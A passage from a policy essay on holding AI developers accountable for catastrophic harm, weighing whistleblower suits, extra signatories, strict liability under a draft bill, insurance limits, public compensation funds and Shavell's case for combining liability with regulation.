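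Public enforcement is more reliable with more than one enforcer. A state attorney general may act when a federal agency won't, though Congress could remove this protection by overriding state law. A legislature could also let employees sue in the government's name, as the False Claims Act does. They don't need to have been harmed themselves, and they can often continue the case if officials decline to take it over.

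Rewards for such employees would raise the chance of detection. If that chance doubled to 60 per cent, the earlier example would produce 1.2 cases a year instead of 0.6. But if only four people knew about the twentieth test, the company could easily guess who had reported it. In an industry with five large employers, the informant may be giving up a career, so the reward has to be large enough to make up for that loss.

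Adding signatories is less effective than it looks. If ten people signed each report, the same rates would give 200 signatures and three cases a year, but many of those signatures would be false because of the same missing test. Extra signatories are useful more for what they know than for their number, and their signatures can't replace the chief executive's.

None of these remedies compensates the victims. California's SB 53 doesn't make developers liable for harm their models cause to others, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) sets out the advocacy group's draft bill, which would make a developer strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault, if its model caused a catastrophe. The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500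 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Victims could bring class actions, and the developer couldn't argue in its defense that the model had acted on its own.

Under the bill, victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness, but they would still have to connect the model to the harm. The bill would also leave out many losses that are spread across many people. The $1 billion in late fees and wasted time isn't property damage, so the bill would cover those customers only if the payment failure counted as a disruption of critical infrastructure.

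Strict liability for the company could also make officers more willing to disclose a failed test. Under a negligence rule, the test is evidence that the company knew of a danger, so publishing the result may help a future claimant. If the company must pay regardless of what it knew, it gains less by hiding the result.

Insurance can ensure that some money is available, but *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that it settles who pays without settling who is responsible, and that it can make the insured company less careful. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe how careful a company is, and to weaken it when they can't. An honest list of tests would help insurers observe a developer's care. A law that relied on insurance should require the insurer to pay victims even if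 the list was false, and let it then recover the money from the developer. Otherwise victims could lose their compensation because an officer lied.

Insurance also has an upper limit. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) puts it at about $20 billion for a single company. He thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure, which are among the most likely forms of an AI catastrophe. He therefore favours requiring leading developers to insure specifically against catastrophes, ideally through an insurer they own jointly, which could also check their precautions. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in such a requirement, though the limit he describes is also a reason not to rely on insurance alone.

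If a catastrophe caused $100 billion of damage, an officer with $100 million could pay 0.1 per cent of it and insurance perhaps 20 per cent. Companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft have hundreds of billions of dollars in net assets and could pay much of the rest, but a smaller developer might go bankrupt. Victims still uncompensated would need a public fund, which a legislature could finance in advance through a levy on developers. American law caps the nuclear industry's liability at the insurance available to it, and Kierans and colleagues note that the cap does not limit the damage an accident could do.

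Shavell's work also supports combining liability with regulation. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984) compares them on four points: whether companies or regulators know more about the risk, whether companies can pay for the harm, whether victims will sue, and what each system costs to run. Developers know far more about their models than regulators do, which favours liability. But a catastrophe could cause more harm than a developer can pay for, and suing is difficult, both of which favour regulation. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1984), concludes that using both is generally better than relying on either alone.

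An attestation duty would belong to the regulatory half of such a combination, and would leave a hospital's claim for damages untouched.
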